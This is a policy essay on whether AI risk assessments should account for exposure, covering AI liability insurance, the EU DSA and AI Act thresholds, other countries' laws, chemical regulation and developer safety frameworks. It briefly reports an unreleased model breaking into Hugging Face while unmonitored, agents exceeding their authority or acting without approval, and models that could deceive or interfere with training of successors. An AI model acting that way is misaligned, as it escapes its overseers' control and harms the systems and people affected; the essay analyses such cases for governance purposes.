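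Cowbell will offer one of the newest policies to US businesses from 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it can pay when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces unsafe output. It may also cover money that an agent sends by mistake, and the bill when an agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps calling the model. When an agent is stuck in a loop, the heavy use is itself the loss, so an exposure unit based on expected use would not account for it.

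To price such policies, insurers need to ask about the agents. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people supervise it, and whether it works with other agents. They want industry bodies to write standard application forms, and they quote a warning that many insurers don't know their exposure because "they're not asking those questions and they have no data".

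The suggested questions cover an agent's autonomy well but not how many tasks it performs. Insurers would get that from model providers, whose records could show how often an agent makes payments, runs code or changes outside systems. These records would be more reliable than a form that a customer fills in once a year, but customers would have to let their provider share them, and they would not cover models that customers run themselves.

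### Whether insurers can price the exposure

The best evidence that insurers can price AI risk is aiSure, which Munich Re has sold since 2018. An AI company promises its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re pays if the model falls short. Leung and colleagues report that the premium rises with the volume of use and that each promise has a maximum payout. aiSure covers a narrow, measurable kind of failure, which is much easier to price than everything an agent might do wrong.

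Selling a policy doesn't show that its price is right. Munich Re doesn't publish its losses on aiSure, and Leung and colleagues found that two of the main newcomers, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, had been selling AI liability coverage for less than two years. The two companies advertise maximum payouts of $25 million and $50 million. Such a limit lets an insurer survive a badly wrong estimate for one customer, but 10,000 customers with claims of $100,000 each would still cost it $1 billion.

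Insurance prices would be a poor measure of a model's total harm, because insurers pay only for losses their policies cover, and many people who receive bad advice from a chatbot never make a claim. A model could therefore cause slight harm to many people with almost no effect on premiums.

Insurers can already roughly price exposure to routine errors, and counting tasks or payments would make those prices fairer than using revenue does. They can't yet do the same for losses from a fault in a widely used model. Trout and colleagues say that insurers manage such losses with exclusions and low coverage limits, and Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers them across many customers at once.

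## User thresholds in law

Lawmakers usually set a threshold and impose extra duties on every company above it, whereas an insurer can charge each customer a different price. Lawmakers can base the threshold on use, such as the number of users or customers. They can also base it on capability, mostly judged by the computing power used to train a model, or on company size, usually measured by revenue.

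### Three things to count

A user count is a rough substitute for N, the number of queries in the formula for expected harm. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a rough guide to how large hₖ could get, since a more capable model can usually do more damage. Lawmakers use revenue, which doesn't correspond to anything in the formula, mainly to spare small companies the cost of compliance.

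A developer knows a model's training compute before release, when test results can still affect the decision to release it. The developer doesn't have user numbers until months after release, and revenue figures for a full year take even longer.

Thresholds based on usage, revenue or training compute each miss companies that another would cover. A usage threshold is a number of users, customers or visitors above which a law imposes extra duties. Suppose a start-up rents a model from a large developer and builds a companion chatbot with 50 million users, most of whom pay nothing. Only a usage threshold would cover the start-up, because it has trained no model and earns little. If a laboratory trains a very powerful model and offers it to 50 customers, only a compute threshold would cover the laboratory.

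### The 45 million line

EU lawmakers adopted the most important usage threshold for AI shortly before ChatGPT came out, with social media and search engines in mind. The *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU in an average month, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the European Commission must adjust the number if the population grows or shrinks by at least 5%.

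Services count their own users, average the monthly figures over six months and publish the result at least twice a year. Anyone who uses the service during the month counts, with or without an account. Crossing the threshold has an effect only after the Commission, the EU's executive, designates the service, which then has four months to comply.

OpenAI publishes a user count only for ChatGPT's search function. Search Engine Land reported two early figures, 11.2 million and 41.3 million. The second was the average for October 2024 to March 2025 and was 8% below the legal threshold. OpenAI published the next count, 120.4 million, on 22 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*). The count reached about 159 million in late April 2026, and *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter,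 2026) noted that the Commission had not yet decided on ChatGPT's classification.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. The extra duties begin in January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That is more than 14 months after OpenAI first reported a user figure above the threshold.

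The true delay is probably longer, because a six-month average lags behind a service that is growing. If a service grows steadily from 20 million users to 60 million over six months, its average is 40 million, which is below the 45 million threshold even though it ended the period a third above it. ChatGPT's search function went from an average of 41.3 million users in one half-year to 120.4 million in the next, so it had probably passed 45 million by about March 2025, nearly two years before the duties begin. In the meantime, OpenAI released every model from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

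Much of the delay came from the legal question of whether ChatGPT counts as a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, but ChatGPT often answers without searching anything. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should designate ChatGPT anyway, based on what it does for its users. The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to people's queries, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

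### What OpenAI has to do

At least once a year, OpenAI will have to assess the "systemic risks" of its service, take steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The DSA requires services to consider how severe and how probable each risk is, but it doesn't prescribe a test or set a maximum failure rate. OpenAI could presumably use the forecasts from its deployment simulations in the assessment, and an auditor could then check how accurate earlier forecasts were.

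Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain two further duties. OpenAI has begun selling advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe, so it will have to cover them in its risk assessment and publish an archive of them. It will also have to give data to outside researchers. Researchers vetted by regulators can request data for studies of systemic risk, while others have a right only to publicly accessible data. Public data won't help much with a chatbot, because nearly all of its conversations are private. Vetted researchers could request much more useful data, such as failure rates for different groups of users.

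The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules. It has fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million, according to its list of designated services.

### Whether ordinary chats are covered

The 159.1 million figure that led to the designation excludes people who chatted with ChatGPT without using search. It is not yet settled whether OpenAI's new duties cover those chats. The Commission's announcement refers simply to "ChatGPT", and on 6 November the Commission still listed the decision as not yet available, so outsiders couldn't check its wording.

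Vermeulen and Lemoine believe the decision doesn't separate ChatGPT's functions, but they describe only the search function as clearly subject to the duties. They point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, which suggests a designation can cover part of an app. But the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think the chat function is arguably such a system. Even if it isn't, they argue, the assessment would have to cover how the model chooses and presents information.

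The broad reading seems better to me as policy, in other words for the people the law is meant to protect.

ChatGPT can search the web for one reply and answer from memory in the next, so its users don't switch between separate search and chat products. A teenager who describes an eating disorder might get both kinds of reply within a minute. Risks to minors and to mental health arise mostly in long, personal conversations, so an assessment that left those conversations out would miss most of the risk. But OpenAI has an obvious reason to prefer the narrow reading, which would count only search, and a court may have to decide.

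The user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms and search engines. A chatbot that never searches the web and doesn't let users share things with the public is probably neither, however many users it has. A service near the threshold therefore has an incentive to search less often, which could lower its user count, even where a search would make its answers more accurate.

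A chatbot built into a designated service such as X could face the DSA's heaviest duties from its first day there, while the same chatbot might not face them for years as a separate app. The Commission designated X in 2023, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation that covers Grok, X's built-in chatbot. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source says the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

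### Compute and reach in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to AI models directly, whatever product they end up in. Its strictest rules for models concern "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, and must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter this category. It can have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach in about a month. The developer counts the operations and must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. Alternatively, the Commission can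 decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

For such a decision, the Commission has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing power used for training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to
- its reach in the EU market
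- the number of registered end-users

Under the sixth criterion in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The seventh criterion, the number of registered end-users, sets no threshold, so the Act doesn't settle whether a million is a lot. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change in the text, shows that they did not change Annex XIII.

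A model that passes the 10,000 threshold doesn't automatically get the extra duties, because the presumption concerns only one of the seven criteria and the Commission still has to make a decision.

The law is also unclear about whether reach is enough on its own. The definition of systemic risk in the European Commission's *Article 3* mentions "reach", but only for risks specific to high-impact capabilities. On that wording, a weak model with 100 million users would pose no systemic risk. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's introductory explanation, instead treats high-impact capabilities and reach as alternatives. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override it, so the developer of a weak but very popular model would have a decent argument against designation.

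The European Commission doesn't seem to have designated any model under Annex XIII by early December 2026. It has had little need to, because the most capable models already exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Enforcement of the Act also began only on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The first designation may depend on a model's connections to other systems rather than its number of users. The Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

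The 2026 amendments did give user numbers one new role. The 45 million line now helps determine who enforces the AI Act as well as the DSA. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission supervises AI systems that are, or are built into, very large platforms or search engines under the DSA. The lawmakers justify this supervision by the reach of such services and their potential for large harms to society. The Commission starts from the risk assessment and audit that the DSA already requires. ChatGPT would probably have come under the Commission anyway, because the amendments also have the Commission supervise systems whose developer built the underlying model.

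### The United States, China and South Korea

Lawmakers elsewhere have drawn their lines in very different places:

| Law | The line | Who counts | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act | Over 1 million monthly visitors or users | The provider | Hidden labels in AI-made images, video and audio, and a free tool to detect them |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ training operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The developer | A report on each new model and reports of critical incidents; above the revenue line, a public safety framework too |
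| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | The developer | A public safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI (December 2025) | 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users | The provider | A security assessment, with a report to the provincial regulator |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, for powerful models | At least 10²⁶ operations | The developer | Risk management over the model's whole life, with results reported to the government |
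| South Korea's AI Basic Act, for foreign companies | 1 million daily users in Korea, 1 trillion won in total revenue or 10 billion won in revenue from AI services | The company | A representative in Korea |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also targets large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

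None of these three state laws depends on the number of users. They mainly address catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, which a single user could cause. A compute test makes sense for this purpose, but the revenue test is harder to defend. Under SB 53, a company that earns $600 million from other businesses and uses its frontier model only internally has the full set of duties, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue and 200 million free users has the lighter set, even if their models are equally dangerous.

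The compute thresholds also differ. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold and below the American and Korean ones, so the EU would require its developer to evaluate it for systemic risk, while SB 53 wouldn't apply to it.

California's AI Transparency Act sets a threshold based on the number of users, but doesn't require anyone to publish that number. Its wording also doesn't limit the count to Californians, as long as the system is accessible in the state. The low threshold is reasonable because labelling is fairly cheap, whereas an annual audit and risk assessment of the kind the DSA requires could bankrupt a company with a million users and hardly any revenue.

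The Chinese draft has by far the lowest threshold, at 100,000 monthly users in a country of 1.4 billion people. It covers services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally, such as companion chatbots. Applying a strict rule to a narrow group of products is a crude way to account for hₖ, since emotional dependence is much more likely with a companion chatbot than with a search engine. Providers would also have to do an assessment when they launch such a service, so reaching the user threshold would trigger a repeat assessment. The assessment covers the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service, which is closer to an epidemiologist's idea of exposure than anything in the European or American laws.

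South Korea uses all three kinds of measure, but the number of users has only a minor role. A foreign company whose chatbot has a million daily users must appoint a local representative whom the government can contact. Having that many users doesn't trigger any additional testing requirements.

### Testing by the tonne

None of these laws increases the amount of testing step by step as use grows. The clearest example of a law that does is REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, which dates from 2006. Each company that makes or imports a substance has to work out how many tonnes it handles a year, register the substance with the European Chemicals Agency if the total is at least one tonne, and supply safety data that depend on the total:

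| Tonnes a year | Main safety data that REACH adds at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Irritation and allergy, genetic mutations in bacteria, poisoning from a single dose, and harm to water fleas and algae |
| 10 | A 28-day study of repeated doses, a first check for effects on reproduction, short-term harm to fish, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 | A 90-day study, effects on unborn offspring, and long-term harm to aquatic life |
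| 1,000 | A full study of reproduction, effects on unborn offspring in a second species, and in some cases a cancer study |

The tests get slower and more expensive as the volume rises. A company can avoid some by showing they are unnecessary, for instance because people never come into contact with the substance. From 100 tonnes, it needs the agency's approval before starting the longer animal studies.

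Under REACH, volume determines how hard a company has to look for hazards, but a small volume doesn't excuse a serious hazard that regulators already know about. For many older substances in the lowest band, companies must provide the full set of data only if there are signs of danger. But they need special authorisation to use any amount of certain very dangerous substances, such as some that cause cancer.

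A law could apply the same idea to AI by requiring tenfold more testing for each tenfold rise in volume, just as REACH has a new set of tests at each power of ten. By the rule of three, if a system passes n test prompts without a failure, the upper bound on failures in N similar queries is 3N/n. To keep that bound at 3,000 failures a month, a developer with a million such queries a month would need to test 1,000 prompts without a failure, and one with a billion would need to test a million. Automated tests cost far less than a study of rats, and a company with a billion queries a month can presumably afford to run a million prompts.

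The analogy is imperfect because a chatbot's model keeps changing, while benzene stays the same. Toxicologists also agree fairly well on what a 90-day study should involve, but AI evaluators have no such agreement on how to test for delusions.

### Cliff edges and unreliable counts

With a single threshold, a small difference in use can greatly change a provider's duties. Suppose one chatbot has 44 million monthly users and causes ten serious failures per million users each month, while another has 46 million and causes one per million. The first causes 440 failures a month and the second 46, but only the second chatbot's provider has to assess its risks under the DSA. Using several bands, as REACH does, would make the change in duties at each threshold smaller.

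Some services are very close to the threshold. The Commission lists Roblox at 46.6 million users and the pornography site XNXX at exactly 45 million. In May 2025 it ended the designation of Stripchat, another pornography site, after finding that it had fewer than 45 million users. The extra duties lapsed four months later, although the site could have been just as harmful to each remaining user as before.

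Companies count their own users, and near a legal threshold a small error can change which rules apply to them. Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that all three designations in August rest on figures the companies supplied. When the first counts were due in 2023, Spotify reported only "less than 45 million", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds online platforms and search engines of obligation*, and Pornhub reported 33 million. Ten months later, the Commission determined that Pornhub had more than 45 million. Either its audience had grown by more than a third or the original count was too low.

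Self-reporting is still useful for services far above the threshold. OpenAI has reported figures well over it, and *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the company's latest count as 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. A company with four times the threshold can't plausibly claim to be below it. The risk is greatest for services with perhaps 30 to 60 million users, where a different counting method could change whether they meet the threshold.

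Companies also have to decide which users to count. Zalando, which sells its own and other sellers' goods online, reports 74.5 million monthly users for its own retail business and 26.8 million for other sellers' content. It argued in court that only use of other sellers' content should count. The EU's General Court rejected its case in 2025 because Zalando couldn't show which visitors had seen other sellers' products. OpenAI's separate count for search raises a similar problem, and a smaller chatbot company could use the same approach to stay below the threshold.

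People without accounts are harder to count than registered users. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits. If each logged-out visitor came three times a month, those visits would represent about 44 million people. Some of them are also members, so LinkedIn's total audience would be between 45 million and 89 million. A more accurate figure would mean following people across devices, and the DSA explicitly does not require services to track individuals to count them.

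Annex XIII of the AI Act avoids this difficulty by counting only registered users, but this creates a bigger one because many people use chatbots without logging in, and open-weight models have no registration.

Even an accurate count of users would not measure how much each person uses a service, so the DSA's threshold could apply to a chatbot with 60 million occasional users but not to one with 10 million heavy users.

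### Use through other companies' products

A count of one product's users leaves out everyone who uses the same model through other products. Suppose a developer sells access to its model to 100 companies, and each builds an app with 2 million users. The model reaches up to 200 million people, but each app is far below the 45 million threshold. Any fault in the model would be in all 100 apps at once, which is the accumulation that worries insurers. OpenAI's count for the DSA likewise covers only ChatGPT's search function, not the products that other companies build on its models.

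REACH has the same weakness. If 50 companies each import 0.9 tonnes of a substance, 45 tonnes enter the EU and none of the companies has to register it.

Some of the laws partly address indirect use, where people use a model through another company's product. California's AI Transparency Act requires a large provider that licenses its system to make the licensees keep its labels working. The AI Act's compute test applies to a model regardless of who sells it, so the largest models are covered even if their developers have few direct users. Annex XIII comes closest to counting indirect use, because a company that builds an app on a model may be one of its registered business users. But it treats two models with 10,000 business users each alike, even if one reaches at most a million people because each business has 100 customers, and the other could reach a billion because each has 100,000.

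Developers could supply a better measure than user counts. They bill other companies for each token, so they already know how much their models are used through the API. A law could require them to report the total token volume for each model they host, including use through other companies' products, and the number of agent tasks that involve payments or changes to outside systems. Regulators could check these figures against billing records, which companies have commercial reasons to keep accurate.

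## The case for weighting by scale, and the objections

Figures on how much people use each model are worth collecting only if they ought to change what someone does. The general argument that they should has four steps:

1. Safety evaluations exist to inform decisions about harm.
2. The harm to expect from a model depends on its exposure as well as its failure rate.
3. Exposure differs greatly between models, and people can estimate it.
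4. Decisions improve when they take exposure into account.

There is a serious objection to each step, and not every step survives as it stands.

### Measuring a model and judging its risk

An evaluator could reject the first step of this argument. Toxicologists measure the dose of a chemical that harms rats without asking how many tonnes factories will sell, and anyone can then combine the result with sales figures. Evaluators can likewise report a model's failure rate and let others combine it with usage figures. If a model's score changed whenever the model gained users, researchers couldn't tell from the score whether a new training method had made it safer.

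Yu and colleagues partly disagree. They argue that a safety benchmark measures a model's potential to cause harm, which depends on who uses the model and how. In their example, GPT-5 outperforms GPT-2 but may count as less safe, because it could help someone design a weapon. But that is a difference in capability, which a benchmark can measure without user figures. Their advice on wording is more useful. They want benchmark authors to report an "observed frequency" instead of a probability, so that readers don't mistake the result for the chance of harm in real use.

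The objection is right about evaluations, but the division of labour works only if someone has the exposure data. A chemicals regulator can look up tonnage, but someone who knows a model's failure rate usually can't look up how many queries it receives, because the developer seldom publishes that number. The first step should therefore be about risk assessments, in which someone decides what to do about a test result, because they have to account for exposure even though evaluations don't.

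### When one success is enough

Expected harm rises in proportion to use when each failure does separate damage. That relationship may not hold for pandemics, because a single successful attempt to start a pandemic could be catastrophic and a second might add little harm.

Suppose m people with access to a model want to build a biological weapon, and each independently has a chance s of succeeding with its help. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ, as with rare failures:

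| Chance of success for each attacker | 20 attackers | 200 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 20% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Having ten times as many attackers multiplies the risk by about nine with the weaker model but barely changes it with the stronger one, which would give even a single attacker a 20% chance of succeeding. Limiting the number of people who can use a very dangerous model therefore helps only if it keeps out nearly everyone who would misuse it.

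The total number of users is also a poor guide to m. Attackers choose the model that helps them most, so an obscure model without safeguards may attract more of them than a chatbot with 500 million users.

Severity can also outweigh everything else. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as from a popular chatbot whose bad advice kills 100 people a year. Nobody can estimate the risk of such an attack well, but that uncertainty is a reason for more caution because the harm would be irreversible.

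A model can also be dangerous with no public users. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. The company now requires monitoring of every token during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its most capable models, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

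The breach is a strong objection to counting users, but a weaker one to counting exposure, which includes agent actions. An agent that runs thousands of commands on a machine with an internet connection has high exposure, even if its only users are the developer's own staff. Still, a single run can cause a catastrophe, so a low count of any kind can't make a dangerous capability acceptable. The second step of the argument therefore holds for ordinary harms but needs an exception for catastrophes.

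### What developers' frameworks count

Large AI developers publish frameworks that describe when a model needs extra safeguards. The nonprofit evaluator METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that nine of twelve such frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice for the AI Act also calls for developers to define risk tiers by capability, though they may add other measures, such as risk estimates.

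OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains no threshold for users or queries. A model with "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI made that judgement before releasing Astra, so a model can get the highest rating before it has any customers.

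Scale does appear in the frameworks, but mostly as the scale of use inside a company. Before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High hacking ability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Google DeepMind, whose *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels", has extended its approach to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, according to passages quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering.

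Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes furthest, with a table of dangers headed "Capability or usage threshold". One row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some ability to act alone and deceive people. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems used heavily within major AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. The row combines capability with something close to the integration surface. But Anthropic puts no number on "extensively used", and the row doesn't depend on how many customers a model has.

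Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its thresholds on how much a model could contribute to particular catastrophes, and varies the tests by type of release. For a closed service, Meta considers attackers who can only send prompts. For open weights, it adds attackers who can retrain the model. Meta thinks loss of control could be about as likely with internal use as with any other kind.

Meta also gives an example release criterion for models with dangerous knowledge of biology. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on one test, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical attacks. So up to 60% of those attacks could work. If an attacker had a 60% chance on each of three independent attempts, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. Succeeding on this test is far from building a working weapon, and Meta may require higher percentages where the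 deployment increases the risk. But it gives no rule for how much higher they should be for a model that more people can attack.

Relying mainly on capability is reasonable for the dangers these frameworks cover. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta uses similar criteria and leaves gradual harms to its other safety processes.

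OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, sets a lower threshold, which includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 500 deaths a year in separate conversations wouldn't meet that description. OpenAI considers "the scale and probability of harm" and how it will distribute the model when it judges the remaining risk, but it gives no method for combining these factors. These frameworks largely omit the harms for which exposure matters most, so developers need another way to assess them.

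Exposure would matter even for catastrophes if companies said how much risk they would accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many used terms like "severe" without saying how they would measure them. A company that promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in 100,000 would have to estimate how many people might try to cause one.

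Several companies have revised their frameworks since that study. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, partly because of the Hugging Face breach, but had apparently not published it by early December.

### Traffic nobody knows yet

A practical objection to the third step is that a developer has to decide on safeguards before release, when it doesn't know how many people will use the model. ChatGPT's search function nearly tripled its European audience from one half-yearly count to the next, which few forecasters would have predicted.

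Rough figures are often good enough, though. Model B has 50 times as many failures a day as Model A, and it would still have five times as many if its traffic were a tenth of the estimate. Forecasting is also easier when a new model replaces an old one in the same product, because most of the old model's users move to the new one.

A developer that hosts its own model can also choose the exposure by releasing it in stages. Suppose the model has answered n test prompts without a failure, and the developer will accept at most F failures a month. By the rule of three, the largest number of similar queries to allow in a month is

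**N = F × n/3**

If 10,000 test prompts produced no failures and the limit was 30 failures, the developer could start with 100,000 queries a month. If those also produced no failures, it could move to about a million, and then to 10 million. After a preliminary safety assessment, Meta already tries some models on a limited percentage of its users before releasing them more widely.

The method depends on the developer noticing failures and on later users asking similar things. It also fails for the worst harms. If the developer can accept three failures (F = 3), the deployment can be no larger than the test (N = n). If the developer can't accept even one, the permitted deployment is smaller than the test, and the developer needs other evidence that the model is safe.

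Companies also control the usage figures and may have reasons to understate them. That is a reason to let auditors check the figures, along with the published failure rates, most of which the same companies control. Nobody concludes from that control that evaluations are useless. Open-weight models are the exception to the third step, because their developers don't have the usage figures either.

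### The safer model with more failures

The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. If a regulator banned Model B because of its 5,000 daily failures, and all of B's users moved to Model A, which fails ten times as often on harmful queries, that traffic would produce 50,000 failures a day.

In practice, some of B's users would stop using chatbots altogether. Let s be the share of B's traffic that moves to A. The ban reduces failures only if

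s × 50,000 < 5,000

**s < 10%**

The ban would help on this measure only if more than nine-tenths of B's traffic disappeared. In general, if the same people keep asking for the same things, banning the safer model breaks even when the share of its traffic that moves to the alternative equals the safer model's failure rate divided by the alternative's.

Even then, the ban would take away hundreds of millions of harmless answers a day. Let b be the average benefit of a query and c the average harm, with harmless queries included in both averages. Then

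**net benefit = N × (b − c)**

The number of queries, N, affects the size of the result but not whether it is positive. Suppose an average query is worth a tenth of a cent to the user and each failure costs $20:

| Per day | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| Harm | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Net benefit | −$1,000 | $400,000 |
| Gain from halving the failure rate | $1,000 | $50,000 |

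Model B does 50 times as much harm as Model A, but only B is worth having. The same improvement is worth 50 times as much in B. Exposure is therefore a good guide to how much to spend on making a model safer, but not to whether people should stop using it. Real benefits are much harder to value, and the people who receive them may not be the ones who are harmed. Anthropic at least commits to explaining in its regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

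However, the substitution argument is convenient for companies, because any developer can say that its users would otherwise go to a worse model. If two rivals both say this, each can use the other as an excuse to weaken its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, under conditions such as announcing the change publicly and staying more protective than the rival. These conditions reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a company can stay slightly ahead of a rival whose standards keep falling. Substitution is a good reason not to drive people away from B, but it doesn't justify leaving B's failure rate at 1%.

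### Split products and small developers

A developer whose duties grow with use has an incentive to make its products look less widely used. The maker of Model B could sell it as ten apps with 50 million queries a day each. Each app would then fail 500 times a day, but the total would still be 5,000.

The obvious remedy is to add up use by model instead of by product. But companies could then retrain a model slightly for each app and argue that the apps run on different models. Meta's framework already presumes that a version with only minor changes has the same risk level as the original. A regulator could address the problem with a similar rule that adds such a version's queries to the original's total. Lawyers would still argue over what counts as minor, but this would leave a smaller loophole than having no such rule.

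Small developers have the opposite problem, because a test that costs a large company almost nothing could take a start-up's whole budget. A policy paper in *Science* offers a way to decide which tests are worth requiring. Irregular's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* summarises it, and the chief executive of Irregular, an AI security company, is one of the paper's co-authors. A proportionate evaluation has to be:

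- suitable, meaning that it provides meaningful information about the risk
- necessary, meaning that no less burdensome evaluation would work as well
- balanced, meaning that the information is worth its cost

The burden of a test includes computing power, staff effort and disruption to a company's systems or releases. The paper uses tests of how well AI finds software flaws as its working example. It plots each method's effectiveness against its burden, so that regulators can rule out any test when a less burdensome one is equally effective.

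The number of users makes little difference to whether a test is suitable or necessary, but it can determine whether the test is balanced. Suppose a test costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cost each user an average of 10 cents. The test saves an expected 1 cent per user, so it pays for itself only if the model has more than 5 million users. A start-up with 100,000 users could reasonably skip it.

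The answer changes if the fault could cause $10 billion of damage even when the model has few users. A test with a one-in-100,000 chance of revealing and preventing that damage would be worth $100,000 on average, twice its cost. A start-up with a model that dangerous should run the test. Anthropic wants regulators to try to spare smaller developers "unnecessary compliance burden", and this approach would do so without exempting them from tests for catastrophes.

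The cost of some safeguards rises automatically with use. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a job needs. A developer that runs a tenth as many jobs would therefore pay about a tenth as much to run it, though it would still have to build or buy the monitor.

### Three proposals that people confuse

"Weighting by scale" can mean at least three things, and a good objection to one may not apply to the others.

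A combined score multiplies failure rate, exposure and severity into one number. On failures alone, A would score 100 and B 5,000. A school that read the score as a safety rating would choose the wrong model. The score can also hide important changes. If B doubled its traffic and halved its failure rate, its score would stay at 5,000, although every user would be safer. A combined score makes a poor public label, but it is useful to someone who has already decided what to do with it, such as a regulator listing models to investigate.

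Separate reporting lists the failure rate for each kind of query next to the number of such queries. The school can use the failure rate, and the regulator can multiply the two figures to estimate total failures. Substitution isn't a problem, because nobody has to treat a high total as a bad mark. A developer that considers its traffic a trade secret could round it to the nearest power of ten, which would still distinguish A from B. This proposal is the easiest to defend, and it would require little of a developer that hosts its own model.

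Scaled testing uses exposure to decide how hard evaluators should look for faults, but the verdict depends on the test results. Late exposure figures and split products cause the most trouble here. Scaled testing also needs a minimum level of testing based on capability, even for models that only the developer's staff can use. With that minimum, the policy is sensible because a fault in a popular model does more damage before anyone finds it.

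A risk assessment needs different figures for different decisions:

| Decision | Most suitable measure | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Failure rate and severity on the chooser's own kinds of query, with the tools it will connect | Avoiding a model because its many other users produce a high total |
| Approving a release | Forecast failures by severity, compared with what people would use otherwise, plus capability tests | Treating a good benchmark score as a forecast |
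| Allocating audits | Expected harm that an audit could prevent, given the model's total use and integration surface | Auditing the model with the worst failure rate, however little people use it |
| Setting a premium | Expected loss per task or payment, plus a charge for accumulation | Using revenue as a stand-in for use |
| Preventing catastrophe | Worst-case capability and the chance of even one success, including during internal use | Treating a small number of users as a safeguard |
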